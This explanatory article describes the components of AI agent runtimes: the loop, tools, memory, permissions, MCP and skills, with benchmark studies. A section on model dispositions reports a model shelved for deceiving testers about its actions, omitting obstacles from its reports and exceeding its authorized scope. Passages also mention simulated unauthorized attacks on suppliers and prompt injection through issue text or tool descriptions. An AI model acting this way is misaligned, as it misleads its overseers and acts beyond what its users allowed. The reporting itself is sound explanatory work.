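# The Components of an AI Agent Runtime: Model, Tools, Memory, Planning Loop, Permissions and Feedback

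## What an agent runtime is and how a task passes through it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it work on a task over many steps, for example by reading files, running programs or sending messages. That software is the agent's runtime. It builds the text the model reads, carries out the actions the model specifies, stores what later steps will need, limits what the agent can access and ends the task. Many engineers and researchers call it the harness or the scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are runtimes built around their makers' own models.

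It is an open question how much of an agent's behavior comes from the model and how much from the runtime. The answer affects what a benchmark score measures and where a safety rule belongs. Most of the controlled evidence concerns coding agents, which fix bugs and write programs in a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history). Some of it may not apply to agents that handle e-mail or purchases.

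### What happens in one model call

A language model is a large set of fixed numbers, its weights, that turn an input text into a probability for every possible next token. A token is a short word or part of one. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response. This whole process is one model call. The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens the input can hold. The call doesn't change the weights, so they retain nothing from the exchange.

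Suppose a person asks such a model what is in the file `dates.py`. The model can write a command that would print the file, but another program has to recognize that text as a command, run it and put the result into the input of a new call. Similarly, the model can write an e-mail, but it has no connection to a mail server, so another program has to send it. The model can use yesterday's conversation only if a program has saved the conversation, or notes on it, and copies the relevant part into today's input.

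Trivedy (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, similarly lists what models cannot do out of the box: keep durable state, execute code, access current information, and set up the environment for a job. He points out that even ordinary chat needs a kind of runtime, a loop that keeps the previous messages and appends each new one.

A tool call is structured text in which the model specifies a tool and its arguments, and the observation is the result that the runtime returns. A step is one model call together with the actions it triggers. Every step starts from the preamble, the fixed text that contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the tool descriptions.

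### "Agent = Model + Harness"

Trivedy's article, which the software company LangChain published in March 2026, sums this up in the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven runtimes, credits Trivedy with popularizing the formula and traces the phrase "harness engineering" to a passing use by the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto in February 2026. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026), a survey of the field, instead credits Hashimoto and OpenAI with the idea of an agent as model plus harness.

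The idea of an agent is much older than the formula. Guo and colleagues cite Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who described an intelligent agent as a system in an environment that it can perceive and act on in pursuit of goals. Hand-written rules or a policy learned by trial and reward could determine the system's actions. A language model now does this, so one runtime can handle tasks that its programmers never listed.

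The model and the runtime are not independent. As Trivedy notes, companies now train models further inside the runtimes they will ship with, and a model can then perform worse when developers change the logic of a tool it was trained with.

### A definition that can exclude something

Trivedy also writes, "If you're not the model, you're the harness." On that reading the word covers any code at all that sits near a model. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes a stricter definition. A system qualifies only if it meets four conditions while the task is running:

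- It runs an agent loop, in which the next step depends on what the previous one brought back.
- It has a tool interface through which the model can alter an external environment, by editing files or running commands. Read-only access does not count.
- It manages the context: it selects what enters and leaves the model's input according to the content of the task or of the latest observation. A mechanical cut when the text grows too long does not count.
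- It has at least one control mechanism that works whether or not the model cooperates. A cap on the number of tool calls counts. A log entry does not, because the run continues just as it would have without it.

An agent runtime can use several control mechanisms. A budget is a limit on tokens, steps, time or money, and the runtime ends the task when it reaches that limit. A verifier is anything that checks the agent's work, such as a test suite, a compiler, another model or a person. A permission is a rule, enforced by software outside the model, that allows an action, forbids it or requires approval. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes an action can reach.

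De Macedo argues for each condition by describing what happens without it. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools that act, the model cannot act on the repository. Without context management, old output builds up and crowds out what matters for the current step. Without control, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it claims. His main concern here is an agent that meets an obstacle and falsely reports success. The documentation of OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has nearly the same division, with four responsibilities for the agent component: a reasoning-action loop, tool orchestration, context management and security validation.

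De Macedo then classifies six well-known products, and all six pass. He concedes that this proves little, since he picked them because people already called them harnesses. The borderline cases are a better test.

A fixed pipeline that always retrieves documents, generates a text and formats it has tools but no loop in the required sense, because no observation can change what it does next. Its selection of context is also fixed. De Macedo excludes it as a different kind of system, without implying that it is worse. Barbaste and colleagues mention Agentless, a system whose developers report that a fixed sequence of locating bugs, repairing them and validating the repairs competes with agent loops on a set of bug-fixing tasks.

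A chatbot that may run one web search before it answers would fail de Macedo's tool condition, though he does not discuss this case, because a search reads the environment without changing it. A research assistant that runs forty searches, choosing each query based on the last result, has a loop but would also fail unless it could write a file or run a command. Most people would call that assistant an agent. The requirement to alter something fits coding agents, for which de Macedo wrote the definition, better than it fits agents in general.

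### mini-SWE-agent, the minimal runtime

The most awkward case for the definition is mini-SWE-agent, a well-known and very small program that a team from Princeton and Stanford built as a research baseline. According to the project page, *Nano SWE Agent*, the agent class takes about 100 lines of Python and gives the model a single tool, the bash shell. The model uses bash for everything, from listing files to editing code.

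The program puts the system prompt and the task into a list of messages. It then checks the limits on cost and number of steps, sends the entire list to the model and appends the reply. It extracts the shell commands from the reply, runs them and appends their output to the list. It repeats this process from the limit check until a step produces an exit message or the run hits a limit. Gulati (2025) observes in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* that the program does not rely on model providers' interface for tool calls, because it can parse commands out of the plain response.

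Each command runs in a new process, so a change of directory does not carry over to the next command. The model has to repeat it at the start of each command that needs it. The benefit of this design is that the developers can move the agent into a sandbox by replacing only the function that executes commands.

mini-SWE-agent has the loop, the tool and the controls, since its limits hold whatever the model does. It fails de Macedo's context condition, because its history only ever grows and nothing selects what stays. By the letter of his test it is a "naive wrapper". Barbaste and colleagues adopt the core of his definition and count the program as a harness all the same; for them an unbounded history is the smallest form that context management can take. The developers report a score above 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues that human annotators have checked.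 The figure is self-reported, but it makes it hard to dismiss the program as something less than a working agent.

De Macedo's own text also fits poorly with the strict reading. He accepts as an "embryonic harness" a minimal loop that reruns the test suite at each step, and he does not say how that loop would choose its context. On the looser reading, which is more useful, every runtime has some policy about what the model sees, even if the policy is to append everything. The drawback is that the context condition then excludes almost nothing that has a loop.

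The figure of 100 lines covers only the agent class. Barbaste and colleagues put the whole source tree at around 5,000 lines, and the program uses an outside library to communicate with model providers.

### Frameworks, evaluation harnesses and orchestrators

A framework is a library that a developer imports to build an agent, and a runtime is the program in which the finished agent runs. LangChain and LangGraph are frameworks. Arize's *What is an agent harness?*, a vendor's blog post, objects sharply to calling either of them a harness, because a human still has to connect the pieces. Barbaste and colleagues found no general-purpose agent framework in the runtime code of any of their eleven systems. They also say the distinction between frameworks and runtimes is disappearing. Makers of runtimes now offer them as importable libraries, and LangChain has released its own runtime, Deep Agents,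 built on LangGraph.

An evaluation harness runs an agent on a set of tasks and scores the results. It wraps an agent, whereas a runtime wraps a model. In SWE-bench, the benchmark that supplied the 500 checked issues, an agent works on each task, and the harness moves from task to task and records whether each solution works. To compare models, the SWE-bench team runs them all in the same runtime, mini-SWE-agent.

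"Orchestrator" has two meanings in this literature. De Macedo uses it for a workflow engine that chains predefined steps, much like the fixed pipeline above. Barbaste and colleagues use it for software that coordinates several complete runtimes. Their example is Omnigent, which Databricks released in June 2026 and which can have Claude Code hand a job to Codex. Neither kind of orchestrator itself runs the loop of acting and observing on a single task. A subagent, by contrast, is a second model loop that the first one starts inside a runtime, with its own context and usually fewer tools.

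### The parts of a runtime

Barbaste and colleagues give the most detailed account of what runtimes contain, comparing eleven systems across seven subsystems. Four come from companies that train their own models: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. The other seven are open-source projects: OpenHands, Aider, mini-SWE-agent, Hermes, Pi, OpenCode and OpenClaw. The study includes OpenClaw for contrast, because it is a personal assistant that works through messaging services and delegates coding to other agents. For each subsystem, the table gives the smallest and largest forms in the study. The last column gives the closest match among six broader components of an agent: model, tools, memory, planning loop, permissions and feedback.

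| Subsystem | What it does | Smallest form | Largest form | Nearest component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls with actions; handles stopping and recovery from failure | mini-SWE-agent: one loop over one shell tool | OpenHands: a conversation rebuilt from a permanent log of events, with actions in parallel | Planning loop, feedback |
| LLM integration | Communicates with model providers and assembles the prompt | mini-SWE-agent: one library call and one template | Hermes: five hand-written connection types and 29 provider profiles | Model |
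| Tools and actions | Defines and executes what the agent can do | mini-SWE-agent: bash only | Claude Code: 43 tools, some loaded only on demand; Codex: tool calls in the form of program code | Tools |
| Memory and context | Rations the context window; keeps knowledge between sessions | mini-SWE-agent: a history that grows without limit | Codex: a memory across sessions that the agent maintains; Gemini CLI: graph-based distillation of the context | Memory |
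| Safety and permissions | Determines what runs, what needs approval and what is forbidden; isolates execution | mini-SWE-agent: cost and step limits | Codex: policy rules, a model that reviews approvals, and a sandbox on three operating systems | Permissions |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates subagents | Aider: none | Claude Code: subagents that can start further subagents | Planning loop |
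| Extensibility | Lets users add capabilities | mini-SWE-agent: interchangeable Python classes | Pi: a core in which everything is an extension; Codex: plugins from a marketplace | Mostly tools |

The two divisions do not match exactly. The model has no row because the study is about what surrounds it, and LLM integration is only the connection to it. Feedback has no row either. Test results and error messages reach the model through the tools and the loop, so the code that handles them is spread across several subsystems. Guo and colleagues divide the system differently. They define an LLM-based agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is one or more models and H is the harness. They split H into an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a state store, and a verification and governance layer, which combines feedback with permissions. No experiment could show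 that one of these divisions is correct, but the choice matters when researchers switch off "the memory" or "the verifier" and measure the effect, because the label alone does not identify the code they removed.

Barbaste and colleagues read source code and did not run the systems against one another, so the map shows how the systems are built, not how well they perform. Ten of the source trees are public. For Claude Code, they used a source snapshot that circulated publicly in March 2026 without an official release, which they call the weakest part of the study for reproducibility. The shipping product has changed since then. The figure of 43 tools and the nested subagents in the table both depend on that snapshot. Barbaste and colleagues expect counts of tools and features to go out of date within weeks, but the seven-part anatomy to last.

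### One task from start to finish

An invented but typical example shows how the components work. A developer maintains a small invoicing program that reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March, but the European customer who reported the bug meant 3 April. The developer tells an agent to fix the bug, filed as issue 214, and open a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues can review before merging it.

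1. The runtime builds the first input. It places the preamble at the top, then a file of project notes that explains how to run the tests, then the developer's request. The notes come from long-term memory, which is information stored outside the context window that survives the end of a session. Context management and memory have acted, and the model has not run yet.

2. The runtime calls the model, which outputs a tool call to fetch issue 214. A permission rule allows reading without approval, so the tool fetches the text and the runtime returns it as an observation. The text comes from a stranger. If it contained a line such as "also upload the customer list", and the model treated that line as an instruction, this would be a prompt injection: no authorized person gave the order.

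3. Over the next few steps the model outputs calls that search the code for the function `parse_date`, open the file and run the function on the date from the issue. The tools do the work, and the wrong answer, 4 March, is the first feedback. It confirms the bug.

4. The model outputs an edit that makes the function read the day first. A permission rule allows edits inside the project folder, and the sandbox would block a write anywhere else. The editing tool changes the line.

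5. The model calls for the test suite, which acts as the verifier. Two tests fail, because American customers write the month first. The loop carries this feedback into the next model call, and the model outputs a second edit that takes the order from each customer's country setting. The tests pass.

6. Test logs and file contents now fill most of the context window. The runtime carries out compaction: it replaces the older part of the history with a shorter version that keeps the request, the cause of the bug and the list of changed files. This is context management again, and the model no longer sees any detail that the shorter version omits.

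7. The model outputs commands to upload the change and open the pull request. A permission rule requires approval for anything that leaves the machine, so the runtime pauses and shows the commands to the developer, who agrees. The tool runs them and returns the address of the pull request.

8. The model writes a short report without a tool call. The loop treats such a response as the end of the task. It would have stopped the work earlier if the run had used up its budget. The runtime saves a note for later sessions that date order depends on the country setting.

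Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle in Claude Code. In its example, an agent asked to fix failing tests takes four steps: it runs the tests and finds three failures, reads two files, makes the edit and reruns the tests, and then reports in plain text. A cap of two steps with tool calls would have ended the session just before the edit, and an observer who saw only the outcome might well blame the model for the failure. When a permission rule denies a tool call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

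The hundred-line agent could also take on the invoicing task, but it would skip several of the eight stages. Barbaste and colleagues describe it as having no memory between sessions and no compaction, so a long enough test log would exhaust the context window. Its safety subsystem consists of limits on cost and steps, so it would not pause for the developer before the upload.

The original agent might also take a different path if it reran the same task with nothing changed, because the model can sample different tokens. It might find the country setting at once, or it might open the pull request without requesting a test run.

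## The model: what the weights supply

A model with weights θ is a function that takes a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ and returns a probability distribution over the next token, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ; θ). The function has no other input, so it is stateless. Two calls with the same sequence return the same distribution, apart from small rounding differences, whatever happened between them.

The runtime therefore has to resend the whole history at each step. If the preamble has *P* tokens and each step adds *a* tokens, then *n* steps need *nP* + *a*·*n*(*n*−1)/2 input tokens. With a preamble of 5,000 tokens, 1,000 new tokens per step and 50 steps, the total is 1,475,000, although the last input is only 54,000 tokens long. Providers reduce the cost by caching intermediate results for text they have already processed and charging less for that text. Liu and Han (2026) compared three runtimes on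 coding tasks in *What Does a Harness Buy?* and found that nearly all input tokens came from the cache. One vendor charged 28.7% of the full price for cached tokens and another charged 3.3%. The cache saves computation but gives the model no memory, since the model's output distribution would be the same without it.

### Sampling and reasoning effort

The model computes a score zᵢ for each possible token i, and software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the software always picks the top one. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

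These settings apply to a single call and don't change the weights. None of the runtimes that Liu and Han tested (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) sends any, so the provider's defaults apply. Setting the temperature to zero would not make an agent repeatable. Liu and Han cite a study by Bjarnason and colleagues in which pass rates at temperature zero still had a standard deviation above 1.5 points over ten identical reruns. Small differences in rounding or timing are a likely cause, because they can change a token, and one changed token alters every later input.

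Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. A reasoning-effort setting controls roughly how much they write, and more reasoning uses more tokens and takes longer. A benchmark score therefore applies to a model at a particular setting. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra at its "xhigh" setting with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum.

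Reasoning may help more in some agent harnesses than in others. When Liu and Han turned it off for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 45 hard tasks, the pass rate fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 points in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. This evidence is weak because 11 points is only five tasks, and they calculate that a 45-task set detects a 13-point difference only about half the time.

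### Tool calls and private reasoning

The model generates a tool call as text, like the rest of its response. Developers train it on transcripts in which the input describes some tools and the response contains a marker, a tool's name and its arguments in a fixed notation. This training makes the model more likely to produce that pattern in similar situations. The runtime's parser, which finds tool calls in the response, must recognize the same notation.

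A model's performance can depend on whether the runtime can read its tool calls. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) reports that SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, an open model trained for coding, solved 52.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands runtime but only 8.4 percent in OpenCode, with the same weights. The score was lower because OpenCode's parser could not read the model's tool calls and found no action at all in most runs.

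Private reasoning is text the model generates before its visible response, and the provider may hide it from the user. The next model call includes this text only if software adds it to the input. In the invoicing example, suppose the model reasons that the date order depends on the customer's country, then outputs a tool call to open a file. If the history keeps only the tool call, the next model call won't include that conclusion, and the model may have to work it out again.

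According to Liu and Han, Claude Code keeps the reasoning in the history, which makes later inputs longer. OpenAI's interface represents earlier reasoning as separate items in the conversation. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that, starting with GPT-6.2, the interface drops these items when it detects that the client has edited the earlier history, switched to a lower model version or changed the user's account or organization. A runtime that rewrites its history to save space may therefore lose the reasoning as a side effect.

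### Habits learned in one runtime

The weights supply knowledge and skill, habits of tool use, and dispositions. In the invoicing task, knowledge includes the fact that Americans write the month first in dates, and skill includes reading Python. Both come largely from pretraining on large collections of text. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as compressing world knowledge and habits of reasoning into the weights. Habits of tool use include running the tests after an edit or searching before opening a file. Dispositions include staying within the task's authorized scope.

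Models acquire their habits of tool use mainly from later training on agent transcripts, and most open transcripts for coding come from OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues tested what happens when models trained on such transcripts run in other runtimes. They built a layer that intercepts a runtime's requests, translates them for a different model and returns the response in the format the runtime expects. This let them use the same model with several runtimes without modifying the runtimes.

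The study tested four open models with 30 to 32 billion weights that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, for agent work. Two were trained on OpenHands transcripts and two on data from other sources. The study also tested the base models, the versions before fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, with at most 100 turns per task.

| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
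|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 26.4 | 35.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 (base) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

The Nebius model falls from 49.7 to 20.4 percent, the 29-point loss that Liu and Han cite. Its base model also falls, by 11 points, between the same two runtimes. The other 18 points are improvement from fine-tuning that did not carry over to mini-SWE-agent. All the OpenHands figures except the one for Qwen3-32B were previously reported, so differences in setup may also contribute to the losses.

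Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the divergence, because scores vary less across runtimes for both base models than for any fine-tuned one. The gap between best and worst scores is 14 and 21 percentage points for the base models and 28 to 44 for the fine-tuned ones. But the pattern does not hold for proportional losses, since the base model Qwen3-32B loses 72 percent of its best score in its worst runtime, while the fine-tuned Nebius model loses 59 percent. Every fine-tuned model also beats its base in every runtime, except SWE-Lego in OpenCode, where the parser failed.

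*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) proposes a way to separate the model's influence from the runtime's. It treats an agent's average reward as a ceiling set by the runtime minus a mismatch, which is the reward lost because the model uses that runtime imperfectly. Training in a fixed runtime can change only the mismatch, while a new runtime can change both. The paper tests this on small browser tasks with a runtime that lets the model send several clicks at once. This raised the ceiling slightly and the mismatch by about ten times as much, so the unchanged model did worse. After training with the new runtime, the model did better than the original had done in the old one. Developers who compare runtimes using a fixed model can therefore reject a design that would be better after training.

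Training in several runtimes might reduce a model's dependence on any one of them. The Nex-N1 model in the table was trained on transcripts in many formats, yet it solved only 15.6 percent of tasks in mini-SWE-agent. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports better results with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns reward. Models that practiced in many runtimes performed better when the runtime changed than models that practiced in one. Both findings can hold, because varied training can reduce the dependence without eliminating it.

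Liu and Han tested two models and found that neither had a clear advantage in its maker's runtime, so it would be a mistake to apply the 29-point figure to leading commercial models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 21 of 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own runtime and 19 to 23 in the other three runtimes. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 in Anthropic's Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. A test with so few tasks could miss a moderate advantage.

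### When a skill moves from the prompt into the weights

The model and runtime are harder to separate when developers train a model to do what they used to request in a prompt. Thangarajah and colleagues did this with planning. They ran another open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, in Claude Code. It solved 42.8 percent of the tasks when the prompt contained only the issue, and 48.2 percent when they used the prompt to first request a repair plan of at most eight steps and then tell the model to follow it.

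They then fine-tuned the model on 576 successful transcripts from a different model, GLM-4.7, each with a plan followed by its execution. The fine-tuned model solved 52.8 percent when it wasn't asked for a plan and 55.8 percent when it was.

A practical way to locate the skill is to replace one component and see whether the improvement remains. The improvement remains without the planning prompt, so the weights now hold the skill, but most of the improvement disappears outside Claude Code. Without the planning prompt, fine-tuning adds 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. Thangarajah and colleagues report larger gains of 7.0 and 3.4 points for the last two, but in that comparison only the trained model had a planning prompt. The weights seem to hold some general skill and more skill at working in Claude Code.

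It is also unclear whether the skill is planning. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that training on successful transcripts of any kind might explain part of the gain, and they did not train a comparison model on execution alone.

Whoever maintains the agent can read, edit or delete a prompt, but changing a trained skill takes more training. The skill also goes with the model into every runtime. Zhou and colleagues favor keeping procedures in files outside the model, partly because a model that has to reconstruct a long procedure each time does so inconsistently.

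A model trained alongside an external aid may come to depend on it. *JoMoHa* (2026) alternated between updating a model and updating a runtime on simulated household tasks. Without the learned runtime, an earlier version of the model succeeded on 82.5 percent of tasks and a later version on 48.0 percent. Dependence on the runtime may explain the drop, but so could ordinary forgetting during training.

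### Dispositions and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision

An agent that cannot reach a test server might report the problem, or it might search for a password to another server. A capable model can do either, and training affects which is more likely. OpenAI describes alignment changes for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranging from what went into the pretraining data to how behavior was graded in reinforcement learning.

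Later that month OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

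The same model had improved at complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope with letting it push through obstacles. Persistence helps an agent fix a failing test, but it is dangerous if the agent also tries to get around a missing permission.

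Dispositions are also hard to measure, and different tests can rank the same two models in opposite orders. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 48 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards and 0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

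OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Even within one setting, zero failures in 100 independent trials are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports its work. GPT-6.1 had two problems, one of which was with honest reporting. Prompts can still influence such tendencies, and OpenAI's guide advises developers to specify which decisions need the user's input.

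### Access, persistence and enforced limits

The weights supply a model's skill, but even a stronger model needs the runtime to supply tools and access. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability as Critical because "with the right tools and access" it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems.

Anything that persists between calls also has to be stored outside the model, because a call leaves the weights unchanged. A developer could train the model on today's transcript, but that is a separate process that produces new weights.

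Finally, a disposition cannot enforce a limit, because it only makes some outputs less likely. If a model exceeded its scope with probability p at each step, independently of other steps, the chance of at least one violation in n steps would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, that is 63 percent over 1,000 steps. A permission rule outside the model can block an action whatever the model outputs, provided that the rule covers the action and the code works. OpenAI used this kind of limit after its training pause in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access.

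## Tools: how text becomes action

Most runtimes turn the model's text into action through typed tools. A typed tool is a function with a name, a description and an argument schema, which is a machine-readable list of the function's inputs and their types. The runtime puts all three in the preamble, the model outputs a call in the expected notation, and the runtime checks the call before running it.

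### One tool call, step by step

In the invoicing example, the model edited `dates.py` so that the program would read the day first. An editing tool for that job could have this entry in the preamble:

```json
{
  "name": "edit_file",
  "description": "Replace one piece of text in a file. The old text must occur exactly once.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {"type": "string"},
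      "old_text": {"type": "string"},
      "new_text": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["path", "old_text", "new_text"]
  }
}
```

Apart from habits learned in training, the model has nothing else to go on. It outputs this call:

```json
{
  "name": "edit_file",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "dates.py",
    "old_text": "%m/%d/%Y",
    "new_text": "%d/%m/%Y"
  }
}
```

The old text is Python's notation for month, day and year, and the new text puts the day first. The runtime then works through the call:

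1. It parses the response, which means finding the call and separating the tool's name from the arguments.
2. It validates the call against the schema. The tool must exist, and the call must contain all three arguments as text.
3. It applies the permission rules, which here allow edits inside the project folder.
4. It runs the tool, which has conditions that the schema doesn't express. The file must exist, and the old text must occur in it exactly once.
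5. It returns an observation, such as the changed lines.

If one of these checks fails, the observation is an error message. Suppose `dates.py` used the same date format in two functions. The old text would match both places, so the tool would return an error message with an instruction to include a longer piece of the old text. The next model call includes that message, so the model can output a corrected call one step later.

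Some runtimes repair faulty calls themselves. Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes converts a number that arrives as text, such as "42", into a real number. When Gemini CLI can't find the text an edit should replace, it tries looser and looser matches and finally uses a separate model call to repair the edit. OpenCode and Hermes each try about nine kinds of match. Such repairs can save a step, but a loose match may change the wrong place. Claude Code accepts only an exact match. Barbaste and colleagues argue that stronger models make strict matching the better choice, citing Mistral Vibe's switch to it between April and July 2026. The switch is weak evidence, because by their own account Mistral Vibe's old tool used approximate matches only to write better error messages.

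A tool's description doesn't enforce anything. According to its description, OpenCode's editing tool will fail if the model hasn't read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks which files the model has read, so an edit to an unread file would go through.

### Typed tools, a bare shell or code

A runtime can instead offer a single shell tool whose only argument is a command. The model's training covered many shell commands, so the preamble can be short, but the runtime receives only a string and has to determine what the command would do. A third design lets the model write a program, usually in Python, that calls tools as functions.

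In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) made the case for purpose-built tools. They coined the term agent-computer interface for the commands an agent can use and the format of the results. They argued that a shell suits people better than models because its commands have dozens of options, its output can be very long, and it gives no feedback after an invalid edit. Their interface had a few simple commands. A viewer showed 100 lines of a file at a time, and an editing command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result. If an edit introduced certain syntax errors, the runtime discarded it and showed the model the error. A search with more than 50 results returned only a suggestion to search more narrowly.

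Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 bug-fixing tasks. With a worked example in both prompts, it solved 18.0 percent with their interface and 11.0 percent with only a shell, a gain of 7.0 points. With no example in either prompt, the gain was 9.0 points. They advertise a gain of 10.7 points, but that figure comes from comparing their full system with a shell agent whose prompt lacked the example. They also ran their interface with Claude 3 Opus, but without a shell-only comparison, so the experiment shows a gain for only one model.

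They then changed one part of the interface at a time. Removing the editing command lowered the score to 10.3 percent, and using a viewer that displayed whole files lowered it to 12.7 percent. Most surprisingly, the agent solved fewer tasks with a search tool that showed matches one by one, as many text editors do, than with no special search tool (12.0 percent versus 15.7 percent). It often stepped through every match until it ran out of money or context. A difference of one point is only three tasks, so the smaller effects may be noise.

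The benefit may be smaller for current models. In Liu and Han's test, Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a shell, as in Claude Code. In Thangarajah and colleagues' test, the weaker Qwen3-32B did far worse in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. These results are consistent with the idea that good tools matter most to weak models. However, both tests replaced the whole runtime, so they can't isolate the effect of the tools.

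*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the main source for code as action and presents a method called CodeAct. Suppose the developer wants to know which of 200 stored invoices the date bug affected. With a typed tool that opens one invoice at a time, the model has to output 200 calls, and every invoice enters the context window. With code, the model can write one loop that opens each invoice, compares the dates and prints only the numbers of the affected invoices.

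Wang and colleagues compared Python with JSON (the notation of the call above) and structured text, using 17 models. When a task needed only one call, Python did about as well as the other formats or better for most models. The researchers suspect that developers had specifically trained the commercial models on JSON. The difference was larger on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 percent with Python, 52.4 percent with JSON and 53.7 percent with text. It also needed about two fewer turns on average with Python. Python was best or tied for best for 12 of the 17 models. The exceptions include Claude Instant, which solved 31.7 percent with JSON and 20.7 percent with Python. Most of the open models solved almost nothing in any format.

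Code has drawbacks that a success rate doesn't capture. The runtime can check a typed call before running it, but it can't generally predict what a program will do. A program can also fail halfway. If a program correcting invoices one at a time crashed at number 120, it would already have changed the first 119.

Current runtimes often combine the designs. Claude Code has a shell among its typed tools, and Codex can run tool calls as program code. OpenCode gives GPT models a patch format that originated in Codex and gives other models a search-and-replace tool.

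### Outside tools and the Model Context Protocol

Without a shared standard, connecting *n* runtimes to *m* services could take *n* × *m* adapters. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, reduces this to roughly *n* + *m* because each service provides one MCP server, a separate program that offers tools in a standard form, and each runtime needs one MCP client.

If the issue tracker in the invoicing example had an MCP server, the runtime would connect to it and request its list of tools. The server would return their names, descriptions and schemas, and the runtime would add them to the preamble. When the model outputs a call to one of these tools, the runtime forwards it to the server and returns the result as an observation. The model handles the tool like any other, but the tool's description comes from whoever wrote the server, and a malicious author could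 use it for prompt injection.

Eight of the eleven runtimes in Barbaste and colleagues' study support MCP. Aider and mini-SWE-agent do not, and Pi omits it on principle. Pi's documentation instead recommends ordinary command-line programs with written instructions. The model can read the instructions and then run the programs through the shell.

### Skills and deferred loading

A skill is a written procedure that the runtime can load when a task needs it. Zhou and colleagues distinguish skills, which package know-how, from protocols such as MCP, which specify how an agent and a tool exchange messages. *SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers in a typical skill: a name and description that help the agent find it, the instructions, and supporting files such as scripts and templates. A skill for the invoicing program might explain how to add a new country's date format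 and which tests to run afterwards.

Nine of the eleven runtimes support skills. Eight of those nine put only the short descriptions in the model's input at first and load the instructions when needed. The ninth, OpenClaw, doesn't do this, but it first filters out skills that can't work on the user's machine, for example because a program is missing.

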